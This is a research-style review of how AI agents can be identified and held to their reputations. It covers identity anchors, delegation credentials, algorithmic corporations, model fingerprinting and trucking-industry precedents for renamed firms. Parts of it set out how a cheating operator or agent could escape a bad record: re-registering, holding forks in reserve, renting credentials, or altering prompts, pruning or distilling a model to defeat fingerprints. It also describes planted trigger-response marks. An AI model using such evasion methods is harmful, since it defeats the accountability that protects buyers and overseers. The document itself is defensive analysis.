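A *hash*, a short code calculated from a model's weights, has the opposite problem, because all copies of the model share it. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) combines a model hash with measurements of behaviour, a cryptographic key and a credential that names the human owner. Its theorem on "Sybil and impersonation resistance" shows that an attacker without an agent's private key can't pass as that agent, but it doesn't limit how many new agents the attacker can create. The paper relies on the cost of registration to limit new agents, which offers little protection where registration is cheap.

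### Comparing the anchors

Since software is so easy to copy, the scarce thing has to come from outside it. The table compares five possibilities.

| Anchor | What is scarce | Who checks it | How a cheat might get another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified human | Living people | A government, bank or personhood service | Rent or steal another person's identity |
| Registered company | Filing fees and paperwork | A company registry | Register another company |
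| Signed delegation | Whatever the principal's account requires | The service that issued the account | Open another account |
| Attested hardware | Genuine chips | The chip maker | Rent another machine |
| Domain name | One holder per name | A registrar and a certificate authority | Buy another name |

Of the things an agent's identity could be tied to, people are the hardest to create more of. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, suggest giving each human at most one *root credential* and tying all of that person's agents to it. They mention Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents, or roughly 88 agents per person. A root credential wouldn't stop anyone from running 88 agents, but if all 88 praised the same seller, a rating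 system could count them as one reviewer.

This idea can be combined with Friedman and Resnick's. A person could get one blind-signed root credential for each arena and use it to certify all their agents there. Buyers could then see complaints about the person's other agents without learning who the person was. An operator who kept a fork in reserve would gain little, because the fork would carry the same root credential as the agent that stole.

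Organisations' agents are harder to tie to something that can't be replaced. If any employee's credential can certify a company's agents, a company with 1,000 employees can start again 1,000 times. If the agents are tied to the company itself, its owners can register another. Arbel and colleagues point out that many US states don't require limited liability companies to disclose their owners, and that by March 2025 the Treasury had exempted US-created companies from its own ownership-reporting rules. Buyers may therefore be unable to tell that two companies belong to the same person.

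Some processors can run software in a sealed environment and issue a signed statement about it, called an *attestation*. This can reveal that an operator has replaced the model behind a well-rated name. But *AI Identity* (2026) notes that operators can replicate these environments across machines, so an attestation doesn't prove that an agent is unique. The paper also observes that anyone with enough computing power can create many colluding agents, without having to find willing partners as human colluders do.

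Domain names are the easiest of the five to replace. A web certificate confirms that a site controls its domain, and Let's Encrypt issues these certificates automatically and for free. A domain that customers have used for years may be worth protecting, but a cheat can buy a new one whenever the old one gets a bad reputation.

A platform that accepts any one of these anchors is only as secure as the one that is easiest to replace. Requiring several at once would make a new name harder to get, both for cheats and for every honest newcomer.

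### Delegation from a person to an agent

The third anchor, a signed delegation, shows who authorised an agent. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) adapts the systems that let people log in to one website using an account from another. Suppose a traveller wants an agent to book a flight. The traveller logs in with an identity provider, which issues a token (a signed digital statement) about them. The traveller then registers the agent, which receives its own token. The traveller also signs a *delegation token* that refers to the other two and specifies what the agent may do, when the permission expires and how to check whether the traveller has cancelled it. The airline can verify all three tokens before it accepts the booking.

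The airline then knows that it is dealing with an AI agent, whom the agent represents and what it may do, but not how many other identities the traveller has. South and colleagues allow the chain of delegation to begin with an ordinary email account, which is easy to replace, or with a stronger credential such as proof of personhood. The delegation can be no harder to replace than the account or credential it begins with.

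Agents may also pass work to other agents. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes cryptographic credentials that prevent an agent from passing on more authority than it has. It also describes VERA, a system in which an agent shared by several principals keeps its access as long as one independent chain of permission remains valid. One principal can therefore protect itself by cancelling a dishonest agent's permission while others, who haven't heard about the problem, continue to use the agent. Warning them still requires a shared record.

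*AI Identity* also points out that unless a credential is tied to a particular running copy, an agent can present another agent's identity at any point in the chain. An honest principal could then receive complaints about an agent it never authorised.

### The algorithmic corporation

Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the *algorithmic corporation* or A-corp, which humans own and AI agents run. They intend it to provide both thin identity, meaning a link to a responsible human, and thick identity, meaning an AI agent with coherent goals.

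An A-corp could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Its owner would give a master key to an AI manager, and the manager could issue narrower permissions to other agents. One agent might be able to inspect network settings but not change them, while another could spend up to $100. Every act would need a digital certificate that a bank or supplier could check against a public registry in a fraction of a second.

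The law would treat an agent's action as the A-corp's only if the agent acted with one of these certificates. The A-corp would then be responsible and couldn't blame a disobedient sub-agent. The certificates would also leave a record. In the story about the home network, investigators could have used it to trace the connection to an A-corp and its owner, even though the agents no longer existed.

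If an A-corp caused harm, a court could seize its assets. The owner would usually lose no more than the amount invested. Existing law would, however, allow courts to hold the owner personally liable if they had given the A-corp too little money, mixed its funds with their own or used it to hide fraud. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability partly because it would give people a reason to use A-corps.

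They don't expect voluntary use to be enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never had a chance to check its credentials, and people who buy illegal goods may prefer sellers without any. So the law would eventually require agents to register before taking significant actions, and require businesses to check the agents' certificates. A lighter version would cover only high-risk fields such as finance and healthcare.

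### Would an A-corp behave like a single agent?

Arbel and colleagues argue that sharing resources would make the agents in an A-corp act coherently, even if nobody knew how many there were or what their goals were. Any agent needs money and computing power to pursue its goals. If a manager gives broad powers to an agent with different goals, that agent may spend the A-corp's money on those goals, with no legal way to get it back. The manager therefore has reason to share control only with agents whose goals match its own.

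In their example, one copy of Claude has instructions to book a flight to Istanbul and controls an A-corp. Another copy, told to book a flight to Copenhagen, wants access to the A-corp. The first copy might let the second compare the prices of cars to the airport, and give it more authority as it proves reliable. Managers will sometimes misjudge other agents, but A-corps whose agents fight over money will run out of it and disappear, so the survivors should be those whose agents work toward common goals.

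Arbel and colleagues base the argument on economic reasoning and a comparison with ordinary firms, and offer no experiment. It is most plausible for a long-lived business with substantial assets, whose manager has much to lose and time to learn which agents it can trust. An A-corp set up for one job could finish it before either incentives or competition had much effect.

Coherence also doesn't imply honesty. Competition removes A-corps that waste money, but a well-organised fraud can be profitable. Suppose an A-corp has $1,000 in assets, can steal $5,000 from its customers and would cost $200 to replace. If the owner withdraws the stolen money before a court acts, the court can seize only the $1,000, and the owner is still $3,800 ahead after setting up another A-corp. Courts can reverse transfers made to evade creditors, but they first have to find the owner and the money.

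Copies in different A-corps pose a deeper problem for the claim about thick identity. If the managers of two A-corps are copies that share a goal, they are like the twins Anna and Betty, and seizing one A-corp's assets leaves the other free to pursue the goal. Each A-corp may be internally coherent, but penalizing one will deter its manager only if that manager cares about that particular A-corp.

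Arbel and colleagues expect registration and capital costs to discourage owners from creating an A-corp for every copy, and note that AT&T hasn't set up millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. But a whitewasher needs only one new A-corp to escape a bad reputation. They say they will discuss criminals who escape responsibility by switching identities, but the three objections they then answer concern other matters.

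Much depends on what buyers can see about an A-corp's owner. The article says that owners would have to disclose their ownership and publicly record any transfer, but it also compares an A-corp's certificate to a credit card, which a merchant can verify while the bank keeps the link to the cardholder. If buyers saw only the A-corp's number, they couldn't tell that its owner's previous A-corp had cheated people. The registry could solve this by showing the complaints against all of an owner's A-corps without naming the owner.

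### Standards and government proposals in late 2026

Agent identity has advanced furthest in retail payments. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes three industry protocols. Google's Agent Payments Protocol records the user's permission in a signed document tied to the details of a transaction, and returns a receipt. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and Stripe, standardises how agents check out. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol authenticates agents to merchants. Reid and colleagues report that Mastercard's Agent Pay reached Australia in January 2026, initially for some customers of two banks. The merchant and the banks can see that an agent, not the cardholder, made the purchase.

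Card payments tie these agents fairly strongly to a real identity, because banks check who their customers are. But the protocols mainly establish who is buying. Someone who hires an unknown agent from an open registry learns nothing about the seller from these protocols.

*Provable Authority* also proposes its own protocol, which would check an agent's permission against an organisation's official record of who may do what. Before each transaction, it would set aside part of both a per-transaction limit and an overall limit, then issue a credential that works only once. The overall limit would hold no matter how many copies of the agent existed.

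These arrangements largely exclude agents that people run themselves. Companies can issue credentials to agents on their own platforms, but Reid and colleagues note that people who run their own agents have no comparable issuer, and that a company has no incentive to certify agents it doesn't control. They recommend that organisations adopt existing web standards for decentralised identifiers and verifiable credentials, but these cover only agents whose operators choose to use them. Different vendors' systems may also be incompatible, and no institution is clearly responsible for connecting them.

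Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute wrote their report for Australia's industry department, which published it in August 2026 with a notice that it doesn't commit the government to any action. Existing laws address narrower questions. The European Union's AI Act can require a company to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, but Chan and colleagues point out that those people may still not know which one. Laws in Wyoming and Tennessee recognise organisations governed by software, which Arbel and colleagues regard as a precedent for A-corps. None of these laws limits how many identities an agent's principal can have.

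Basic design questions also remain open. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) asked where agents should need IDs, when an ID should identify the user and how to stop attackers from using IDs to find targets. The payment protocols settle the first two questions for card purchases, but not for agents that write reviews, give advice or hire one another.

### Privacy and exclusion

A blind signature hides a person's name, but Chan and colleagues warn that the times and details of an agent's activities could still reveal its user. They also warn that a company's database linking IDs to accounts could leak, or that an overreaching government could obtain it. Advertisers and political groups could try to influence particular agents, and through them their users.

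A shared root credential would make this worse, because a person's shopping agent and health agent would use the same pseudonym, so their activities could be linked. Separate arenas would prevent that, but the narrower the arenas, the more often a cheat can start again with a clean record. Friedman and Resnick don't settle how broad an arena for trade should be, but they expect narrower ones in sensitive areas, where people care more about anonymity. For example, a member of an Alcoholics Anonymous group may not want comments made there linked to those made elsewhere.

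Identity checks can also exclude honest people. Someone without official documents may fail them, and someone who runs their own agent may have to switch to a company's service to get an ID. Chan and colleagues suggest issuing IDs through a free, automatic service modelled on Let's Encrypt, and would still let agents without IDs use most services, perhaps with rate limits. This is more lenient than Friedman and Resnick's scheme, which works only if people treat ordinary identifiers badly. A cap on the combined business of all unverified agents might reconcile the two approaches, since it would let honest newcomers start while limiting what a cheat could steal.

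### Rented and stolen credentials

Friedman and Resnick expected most people to be very reluctant to let others use their real identity. Chan and colleagues likewise note that a borrower could do lasting damage to the lender's reputation, but they compare lending an identity to adults buying alcohol for minors, which is hard to prevent.

People who never planned to use their credential lose little by lending it. Suppose a tenth of adults run agents in a certain market. The other nine tenths have a credential they don't need there, and some will rent it out cheaply. If a rented credential costs 20, the patient agent in the earlier example, which loses 43 in income while it rebuilds, loses 63 by starting again. Proof of personhood then works much like an entry fee, except that honest people with their own credential don't have to pay it. A broader arena would raise the rental price, because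 the lender's bad record would follow them to more places. Making lenders liable for what the borrower's agents do would raise it further.

Chan and colleagues warn that an attacker could misuse somebody else's ID, and that the innocent owner may lack the money or expertise to prove what happened. They recommend that investigators never treat an ID as conclusive evidence. The same caution applies to ratings, especially when people can't replace their identifiers, because the victim of a false record then can't start again under a new name.

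### When the owner is accountable but the agent is not

Tying an agent's identity to its owner works best when the owner decides how the agent behaves, because a bad record then stays with the person who chose to cheat, even if they copy or rename the agent. If the owner couldn't have foreseen the agent's conduct, the record may still lead them to replace the agent, but other people who use the same model get no warning.

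A useful record would therefore identify both the owner and the software. *AICID* (2026) takes this approach with a prototype registry for AI systems that contribute to scientific research. Each entry lists at least the agent's name and type, its base model and version, its human operator and its published work. Readers who find fabricated results could then check the operator's other agents and other agents built on the same model. But an operator who wants to escape a bad record has an incentive to name a different model, so someone would have to verify the model by testing the agent.

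## Can an AI agent be recognised under a new name?

A *fingerprint* is a measurable trait of a model's weights or behaviour that lets someone recognise the model under another name. Unlike a credential, it doesn't require the operator to declare anything. To check a fingerprint, someone with the model's files can compare weights, but a customer can only ask the model questions, and a website's owner can only observe how a visiting agent behaves.

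### Comparing weights

Fine-tuning a model, which means training it further for a particular purpose, changes most of its weights only slightly. HuRef, a method from 2024, uses this by treating the weights as one long list of numbers and measuring how closely two models' lists point in the same direction. This measure, *cosine similarity*, is 1 when the directions are the same and close to 0 when the lists are unrelated. For example, if fine-tuning changed a model's weights from 2, −1 and 3 to 2.1, −0.9 and 3, the similarity would be 0.999. An unrelated model with weights 1, 3 and 0 would score −0.08 against the original.

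Real models have billions of weights, but a sample is enough. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, describe a tool that works as follows:

1. It reads the index at the start of the model's files, which shows where each table of weights is stored.
2. It picks 32 blocks of 16,384 numbers from each large table. The positions depend only on the table's role, layer and size, so two models of the same shape are sampled in the same places.
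3. It compares the samples with those from 37 well-known models, using cosine similarity and three other measures, such as how widely the weights vary in each layer.
4. It combines the four measures into a probability that one model derives from the other. If it can't calculate a measure, it fills in the average for unrelated models, so missing evidence doesn't count towards a match.
5. It reports a match at 90% or above, and calls anything between 50% and 90% suggestive but not conclusive.

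For a model whose files take up 15 gigabytes, the tool needs about two minutes and 100 to 300 megabytes of those files. A compressed copy of Mistral 7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. In a test of 15 published models against eight possible parents, the tool found all 13 true parent-child pairs and made no false matches among the other 107 pairs. It can also estimate the recipe of a *merged* model, which is made by blending the weights of several others.

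Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation the worst error such a tool can make, and print the scores of unrelated models beside every result. They learned this from a dispute in July 2025, when an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between a Huawei model and an Alibaba model. Huawei denied copying, and people argued about the number for days until someone showed that unrelated models usually score between 0.3 and 0.7.

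*Spanner* (Ritch, 2026) compares several methods on 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs of models. The table shows how many related pairs each method finds at a false alarm rate of 1%.

| Method | What it compares | Related pairs found |
|---|---|---|
| AWM | Weights | 100% |
| Spanner | Weights | 96.7% |
| HuRef | Weights | 86.7% |
| REEF | Activations | 30% |

AWM's creators chose these pairs, and their choice may favour their method. AWM also works only for models that divide text into the same word fragments. Comparing 1,000 medium-sized models with one another would take 86 days and cost about $3,700 with AWM, while Spanner would need 17 hours and $30. Ritch used Spanner to check 101 models whose publishers had named a parent, and found two that looked unrelated to the named parent.

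Most weight comparisons can link a model to models derived from it, but not to others in the same series. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) tested over 110 pairs of models. AWM, one such comparison, gave similarly low scores to pairs from the same series, such as two sizes of Qwen2.5, and to unrelated pairs. Their own method, which compares the overall size of the weights layer by layer, separated these groups better, although Ritch could not fully reproduce the result.

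All these methods require access to the weights. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private, and an operator who runs an open model on a private server doesn't have to show anyone the files.

### Comparing activations

*REEF* (2024) compares two models' *activations*, the intermediate numbers a model computes while processing text. It gives both models the same 200 prompts and treats a similarity below 0.5 as a sign that they are unrelated.

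That threshold turned out to be far too low. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the formula exaggerates similarity when there are few prompts and thousands of activations. Two sets of random numbers scored 0.976 with the original formula and 0.001 with a corrected one. Even with the corrected formula, seven models with no common ancestor scored between 0.61 and 0.80 against one another. Models that learn from similar text apparently represent it in similar ways.

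Tang and colleagues instead compare how the activations change from one layer to the next. They report that this distinguishes related from unrelated models even after fine-tuning, compression, merging or *pruning*, which removes parts of a model.

### Marks planted by the developer

A developer can also train a model to give a fixed reply to a secret trigger. In an example from *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), the model answers "Time Changes Everything" when given a meaningless string of Chinese, Japanese and Russian characters. A model without this training would be very unlikely to give that answer.

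Further training can remove such a mark. *PREE* (2025) found that large-scale fine-tuning almost erased two earlier kinds of mark, while its own still worked more than half the time. *EverTracer* (2025) reports a mark that withstands model merging better than earlier ones.

Planted marks help a developer find unauthorised copies of its own model, but outsiders don't know the trigger, so they need the developer's help to check for a mark. A mark also doesn't distinguish between customers unless the developer marks each customer's copy differently. The developer can do this for downloaded copies, but customers of a hosted model usually share the same weights.

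### Asking the model questions

A customer who can't see a model's weights can still learn a lot from its answers. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) describes two early methods. LLMmap used eight specially designed questions to identify 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy. *Model Equality Testing* compares a sample of a service's answers with a sample from the model it claims to use, and calculates whether the difference is too large to be chance. It can show that the two differ, but not which model the service is using.

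Parikh's own method needs only one-word answers to everyday questions:

1. Ask each known model 96 questions, such as "Name a smell", eight times each, and count its answers.
2. Ask the unknown model some of the same questions.
3. For each known model, estimate the probability of every answer the unknown model gave.
4. Multiply these probabilities together and choose the model with the highest result.

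The estimated probability of an answer is

(n + 0.1) / (N + 0.1V)

where n is how often the known model gave that answer, N is how often it answered the question, and V is the number of different answers from all the models, plus one. The 0.1 stops a single unfamiliar answer from ruling a model out.

Suppose model A named "petrichor" as a smell six times and "lavender" twice, while model B said "lavender" all eight times, and V is 10. If the unknown model says "petrichor", the probability of that answer is 6.1/9, or 68%, under A and 0.1/9, or about 1%, under B. If it then says "lavender", the probabilities are 23% and 90%. Multiplying the two probabilities for each model gives about 16% for A and 1% for B, so A is still about 16 times as likely to have given both answers. Unusual answers that a model keeps repeating are therefore the most useful for identifying it.

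Parikh tested this on 94 models, with one answer to each question.

| Questions | Exact model identified | Right family identified |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.1% | 39.9% |
| 10 | 54.5% | 63.6% |
| 20 | 78.2% | 84.9% |
| 40 | 92.5% | 96.0% |
| 96 | 98.4% | 100% |

The fingerprints also lasted. When Parikh questioned 14 models again, weeks to three months later, their most common answers were the same for 89% of the questions. The method is also cheap. An audit of 96 services cost about seven cents per service, and 92 of them matched the model they advertised.

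Other recent methods have similar accuracy. *DistDNA* (2026) identified 106 services correctly 98% of the time, using four answers to each of 20 prompts. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) used 165 models to test whether a service is the model it claims to be. It wrongly accepted 7.3% of false claims and wrongly rejected 7.3% of true ones, at the threshold where the two error rates are equal. A shorter test of roughly a hundred queries kept both rates below 11%.

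These tests can also mislead. Parikh's method always picks one of the models it knows, so it identifies a new model as the most similar known one. One of the four mismatches in the audit was probably the advertised model with its reasoning turned off, which made it answer like its predecessor. *AgentProv* found that text added to the prompt can make a test reject an honest service. Parikh reports that this happened 67% of the time with Model Equality Testing.

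A threshold that works on the models used to develop a test may also fail on others. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) describes a test that separated all six related pairs of models from all six unrelated pairs during development, but cautions that this doesn't validate the threshold. In repeated runs, one related pair scored from 0.67 to 1, on both sides of the 0.725 threshold.

### Testing whether one model comes from another

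A cheat may fine-tune a model before bringing it back, so it might not match the original exactly. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test for whether a suspect model derives from a particular parent. The test gives both models the same random prompts and counts how often their replies begin with the same word or word fragment. It then compares the suspect in the same way with *control models*, which are known not to be its parent. The suspect counts as a descendant only if it agrees with the supposed parent significantly more often than with every control.

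Suppose the suspect agrees with the parent on 55% of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 40%. A gap that large would almost never arise by chance. If the suspect agreed with the parent on only 43%, the gap would arise by chance about 9% of the time, so the test would not report a match. With many controls, each comparison must meet a stricter threshold to keep the overall risk of a chance match below 5%.

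On more than 600 models, the test detected 80% to 90% of the true relationships, and 90% to 95% of the matches it reported were correct. The share of correct matches depends on how many suspects are descendants. In the larger of the two benchmarks, 383 of 531 models were descendants. If only one suspect in a thousand were a descendant, most matches could be false even if the test worked just as well.

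### What recognition survives

Ritch measured how far several kinds of change move a model from its original, comparing weights with Spanner and outputs with an older method, PhyloLM. The two methods use different scales, so the numbers are comparable only within a column. *Distillation* means training one model to imitate another's answers.

| Compared with the original | Distance by weights | Distance by outputs |
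|---|---|---|
| Compressed to 8 bits per weight | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Compressed to 4 bits | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Compressed to 3 bits | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Merged with another model | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Given long further training | 1.44 | 0.43 |
| Pruned, then distilled | 1.57 | 0.44 |
| Unrelated model, same developer | 1.57 | 0.78 |
| Unrelated model, another developer | 1.57 | 1.16 |

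Comparing weights reliably identifies a model's descendants after fine-tuning, merging and moderate compression. *SELF* (2025) fine-tuned a Llama model until its performance had deteriorated badly, and its weight fingerprint still stayed close to the original. But after pruning and distillation, a descendant's weights look no closer to the original than an unrelated model's do. Comparing outputs still shows the relationship, but it also makes unrelated models from one developer look related. Judged by outputs, one 3-bit copy was further from its original than those unrelated models were from one another.

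Changing the prompt affects only the tests that rely on a model's answers. In Parikh's experiment, with two answers to each of 31 questions, accuracy fell from 98% to 89% when the model had a generic system prompt and to 86% when it had a simple persona. Using four answers to each question raised these figures to 94% and 91%. Real agents have much longer instructions, and Parikh cites another study in which adding one sentence to the system prompt cut a clone-detection score from 0.978 to 0.547.

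Most of these figures come from ordinary changes made by people who weren't trying to hide anything. Bin Adil and Aamir acknowledge that deliberate attacks have defeated fingerprints once thought robust. Neither Ritch nor Nikolić and colleagues tested their methods against an adversary. Tang and colleagues did, and report that their method held up. A whitewasher has a strong reason to avoid recognition, so the published accuracy figures probably overstate how well these methods would identify one.

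### The habits of a whole agent

An agent also leaves traces that depend on both its software and its model. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a website with a flight-booking form, a shop and a forum, and recorded how seven browsing agents and 56 students used it. The agents differed in small, consistent ways. Some pasted text into forms, while others typed it with a few thousandths of a second between keys. ChatGPT Agent pasted with the Windows shortcut even when it reported that it was running on a Mac. A classifier using typing, scrolling and mouse movements told the agents and humans apart almost perfectly. A commercial bot detector from Cloudflare caught only one of the seven agents.

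Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, obtained similar results with six web agents. They identified the agents every time from their behaviour on the page, and 86% of the time from the timing of their requests. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT had nearly identical network connections, but the researchers could distinguish them by their mouse and keyboard use.

Coding agents can be recognised from their work. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (Ghaleb, 2026) analysed 33,580 proposed code changes from five agents. Its classifier, which used traits such as message layout and code structure, scored 97.2% on a measure that counts both missed and false identifications. *AgenTag* (2026) uses the same collection and can also learn to recognise a new agent from a few examples.

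These methods identify products. Thousands of customers may use the same browsing agent, and its typing speed won't reveal which of them sent it. Recognising one operator's agent requires something particular to that operator, such as the agent's instructions or memories. FLIPS, another method that Parikh describes, treats a model with a different system prompt as a separate instance. It identified 237 such instances with 96% accuracy, or 90% when the test included unknown agents. But an agent may get a new fingerprint when its instructions change, and two operators' agents may share a fingerprint if they have the same instructions.

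An agent's memory may make it even easier to recognise. In an experiment in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026), two agents kept their personas but received each other's memories and conversation histories. In all 88 passages the researchers compared, the agent's writing was closer to that of the agent whose memories it now had. An agent that returns under a new name with its old memories might therefore still be recognisable. However, the experiment involved only two agents, and *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) warns that even small changes in context can make an agent's answers inconsistent.

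### Ten thousand suspects

Suppose 10,000 operators use the same model, and one of them cheats customers and returns under a new name. A perfect model fingerprint would match all 10,000, so the platform could not use it to tell which one had cheated.

If an agent-level test always recognises the cheat but wrongly flags 1% of the roughly 10,000 other operators, it will flag about 100 innocent operators along with the guilty one. Each flagged operator then has only about a 1% chance of being the cheat, even though the test classifies about 99% of operators correctly.

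| False alarm rate | Innocent operators flagged | Chance that a flagged operator is the cheat |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 100 | 1% |
| 0.1% | About 10 | 9% |
| 0.01% | About 1 | 50% |

The problem is worse if a platform checks every newcomer against a list of banned agents. With 500 agents on the list and an independent 1% chance of a false match with each, an honest newcomer has a 99.3% chance of matching at least one. If the chance of a false match with each agent is 0.01%, the newcomer still has about a 5% chance of matching at least one.

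The published tests are too small to show that the false match rate is low enough. The tool described by Bin Adil and Aamir made no false matches in 107 pairs, but this could easily happen even if its true rate were 2% or more. To be reasonably confident that the rate is below 0.01%, researchers would need about 30,000 independent comparisons without a false match.

Other evidence can shorten the list of suspects. If only 200 of the 10,000 operators registered in the month after the old name disappeared, a test with a 1% false-positive rate would flag about two innocent operators among them. Payment records might exclude those two. But a cheat who registered the new name before the old one disappeared wouldn't be among the 200.

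### What each method could add to a reputation

| Method | What it identifies | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Weights or activations | A model and its close descendants | The model's files |
| Planted mark | One developer's model | The secret trigger |
| Answers to chosen questions | A model version, or its family if there are few answers | Permission to ask questions |
| Statistical comparison of outputs | Whether two models are the same or related | Answers from both models |
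| Browsing or coding habits | An agent product | Logs or samples of its work |
| Traces of instructions and memory | Possibly one operator's agent | Many samples, collected before and after the change of name |

None of these methods identifies the principal. One person can run agents on several models, and a fingerprint won't connect them.

Fingerprints are therefore more useful for informing buyers than for deterring cheats. A platform could question every rated agent once a week and warn customers when the model behind a good record appears to have changed. It could also group complaints by model or product, so that it can warn people who use similar agents when a fault is found in one. Both uses can tolerate some errors, because after a wrong result an honest operator would have to explain the result or have the agent tested again. Attaching an old agent's bad record to a new name is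 much riskier, and an agent-level match only justifies investigating whether to do so.

### The cost to anonymity

A test that can link a cheat's old and new names can also link the names of someone who has done nothing wrong. If a person's work agent and health agent share memories or instructions, the agents' writing might reveal that one person runs both, even under separate pseudonyms. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) notes that language models have created new ways to identify the human author of an anonymous text.

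Outsiders may be able to recognise an agent without reading what it writes. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) found that, 86.7% of the time, the pattern of encrypted internet traffic was enough to tell which of 50 agents someone was using. Anyone able to watch the connection could learn that a person was consulting a medical or legal agent.

Friedman and Resnick's lifetime identifiers keep a user's activity in one arena separate from their activity in another. Agent-level fingerprints could link the two without anyone's consent. Honest users would be easier to link than cheats because they have no reason to disguise their agents.

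## Should a bad record pass to copies, successors and new versions?

A platform that knows a new agent is an old one under another name still has to decide how much of the old record should carry over. US transport regulators face the same decision with *chameleon carriers*, trucking and bus companies that close after safety penalties and reopen under new names. Their experience is a useful guide to *inherited records*, which pass from an agent to its copies, successors or new versions.

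### Trucking firms that change their names

Companies that carry goods or passengers across state lines must register with the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which records each company's inspections, crashes and penalties under an assigned number. In August 2008, a bus crash in Sherman, Texas, killed 17 passengers. The bus company was a new incarnation of one that FMCSA had ordered to stop operating two months earlier. At the time, a banned company could apply again online with the same name, address and phone number, and FMCSA had no procedure for detecting this.

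The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later estimated how common this was. Its report *Motor Carrier Safety* (2012) looked for new applicants whose registration details closely matched those of an earlier company with a motive to disappear, such as a serious crash, a fine or an order to stop operating. It found 759 applicants with these "chameleon attributes" in 2005 and 1,136 in 2010. About 1.7% of all applicants from 2005 to 2010 had them.

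| New applicants, 2005–2010 | With chameleon attributes | All others |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 5,640 | 320,597 |
| Later had a crash that killed or injured someone | 18% | 6% |
| Later fined | 6% | 2% |
| Later ordered to stop operating | 7% | 11% |

Crashes involving the first group killed 217 people. But the crash rates aren't adjusted for how much each company drove. GAO included applicants that never started operating or soon stopped, while a company that grew out of an earlier one probably had trucks and customers from the start. More driving could therefore explain part of the threefold difference.

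Some of the matches were also innocent. Owners may form a new company after a divorce, a death or a move, and a truck's registration can match because somebody bought it second-hand. In GAO's figures, 0.58% of older companies with a motive to disappear matched a new applicant in 2009, compared with 0.23% of those without one. If innocent matches were equally common in both groups, they would make up roughly 39% of the matches in the first group, or 470 out of 1,198. A rule that automatically passed on the bad record after every match would have penalised the innocent companies too.

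FMCSA responded to the Sherman crash by investigating every bus company and household mover that applied to register, but not freight companies. Of the 3,002 movers that applied by May 2011, 527 switched to a freight application, and officials believed some did so to avoid the investigation. GAO reports that FMCSA extended the checks to all new applicants in February 2016. Checking at registration is easier than acting later because the applicant has to supply the information, whereas once a company is operating, FMCSA has to prove its connection to an earlier company itself.

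### Merging two records

Since 2012, FMCSA has also been able to merge the records of linked companies. FMCSA's *§386.73 Operations out of service and record consolidation proceedings (reincarnated carriers)* (2024) allows this when a company has used a new identity or an affiliate to avoid an order, a penalty or a bad compliance history. The rule lists 13 factors to consider, including shared owners, managers, phone numbers, vehicles, insurance, drivers and customers. An affiliate is a company under the same ownership or control, so the rule covers a second company that was already operating when the first got into trouble, which is the equivalent of an AI agent's fork held in reserve.

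According to FMCSA's *Amendment to Agency Rules of Practice* (2012), a road-safety group wanted the agency to ignore a company's motives for reorganising because they are hard to prove, while the American Trucking Associations wanted motive to count most. FMCSA rejected both proposals. It weighs the company's stated reason against all the other evidence, and leaves the company alone if it reorganised for a legitimate business purpose. FMCSA expected the rule to put fewer than 50 companies a year out of service, compared with 1,136 suspicious applicants in 2010.

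A company can challenge an order by showing that FMCSA made a factual or procedural error, and the challenge normally suspends the order during the review. The company can also ask FMCSA to withdraw the order because the company has corrected the problem. A platform for AI agents would need both procedures, since "this isn't my agent" and "I have repaired my agent" require different evidence. It would also have to act faster, because an order takes effect 21 days after FMCSA serves it, and an agent with many copies could complete thousands of deals in that time.

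Courts have long dealt with a similar problem under the rules of *successor liability*. A company that buys another's assets normally doesn't take on its debts. According to GAO, most US states make four exceptions: the buyer agreed to take on the debts, the two companies in effect merged, the buyer is merely a continuation of the seller, or the sale was a fraud to escape liability. Texas, by contrast, holds a buyer responsible only for debts that it expressly accepted. The "mere continuation" test depends mainly on whether the owners and directors are the same. Under a broader federal test, "substantial continuity", courts also consider the staff, premises, products and name. For an AI agent, the narrower test would depend mainly on whether the principal is the same. Under the broader one, the software and the way it works would also count.

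### Enforcement in 2026

The power to merge records has had little effect so far. Benesch, a US law firm, wrote in *Chameleon Carriers* (2026) that enforcement against reincarnated companies had been "essentially nonexistent" but might be changing. FMCSA can now seek substantial penalties, up to $29,980 for each day that a company keeps operating after an order to stop. In 2012, GAO reported fines of $200 to $500 for a first attempt to evade the regulations.

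FMCSA is also replacing its registration system with Motus, which requires document scans and facial recognition from all new applicants and about 800,000 existing registrants, according to CCJ's *FMCSA readies launch of new motor carrier registration system* (2026). A banned owner could still ask a relative or employee to register, although the U.S. Department of Transportation announced that "the days of cycling registration numbers are over". Heavy Duty Trucking's *FMCSA Pauses Biennial-Update Enforcement Amid Motus Transition* (2026) reports that in September FMCSA stopped penalising some companies for late registration updates while it fixed problems with the system.

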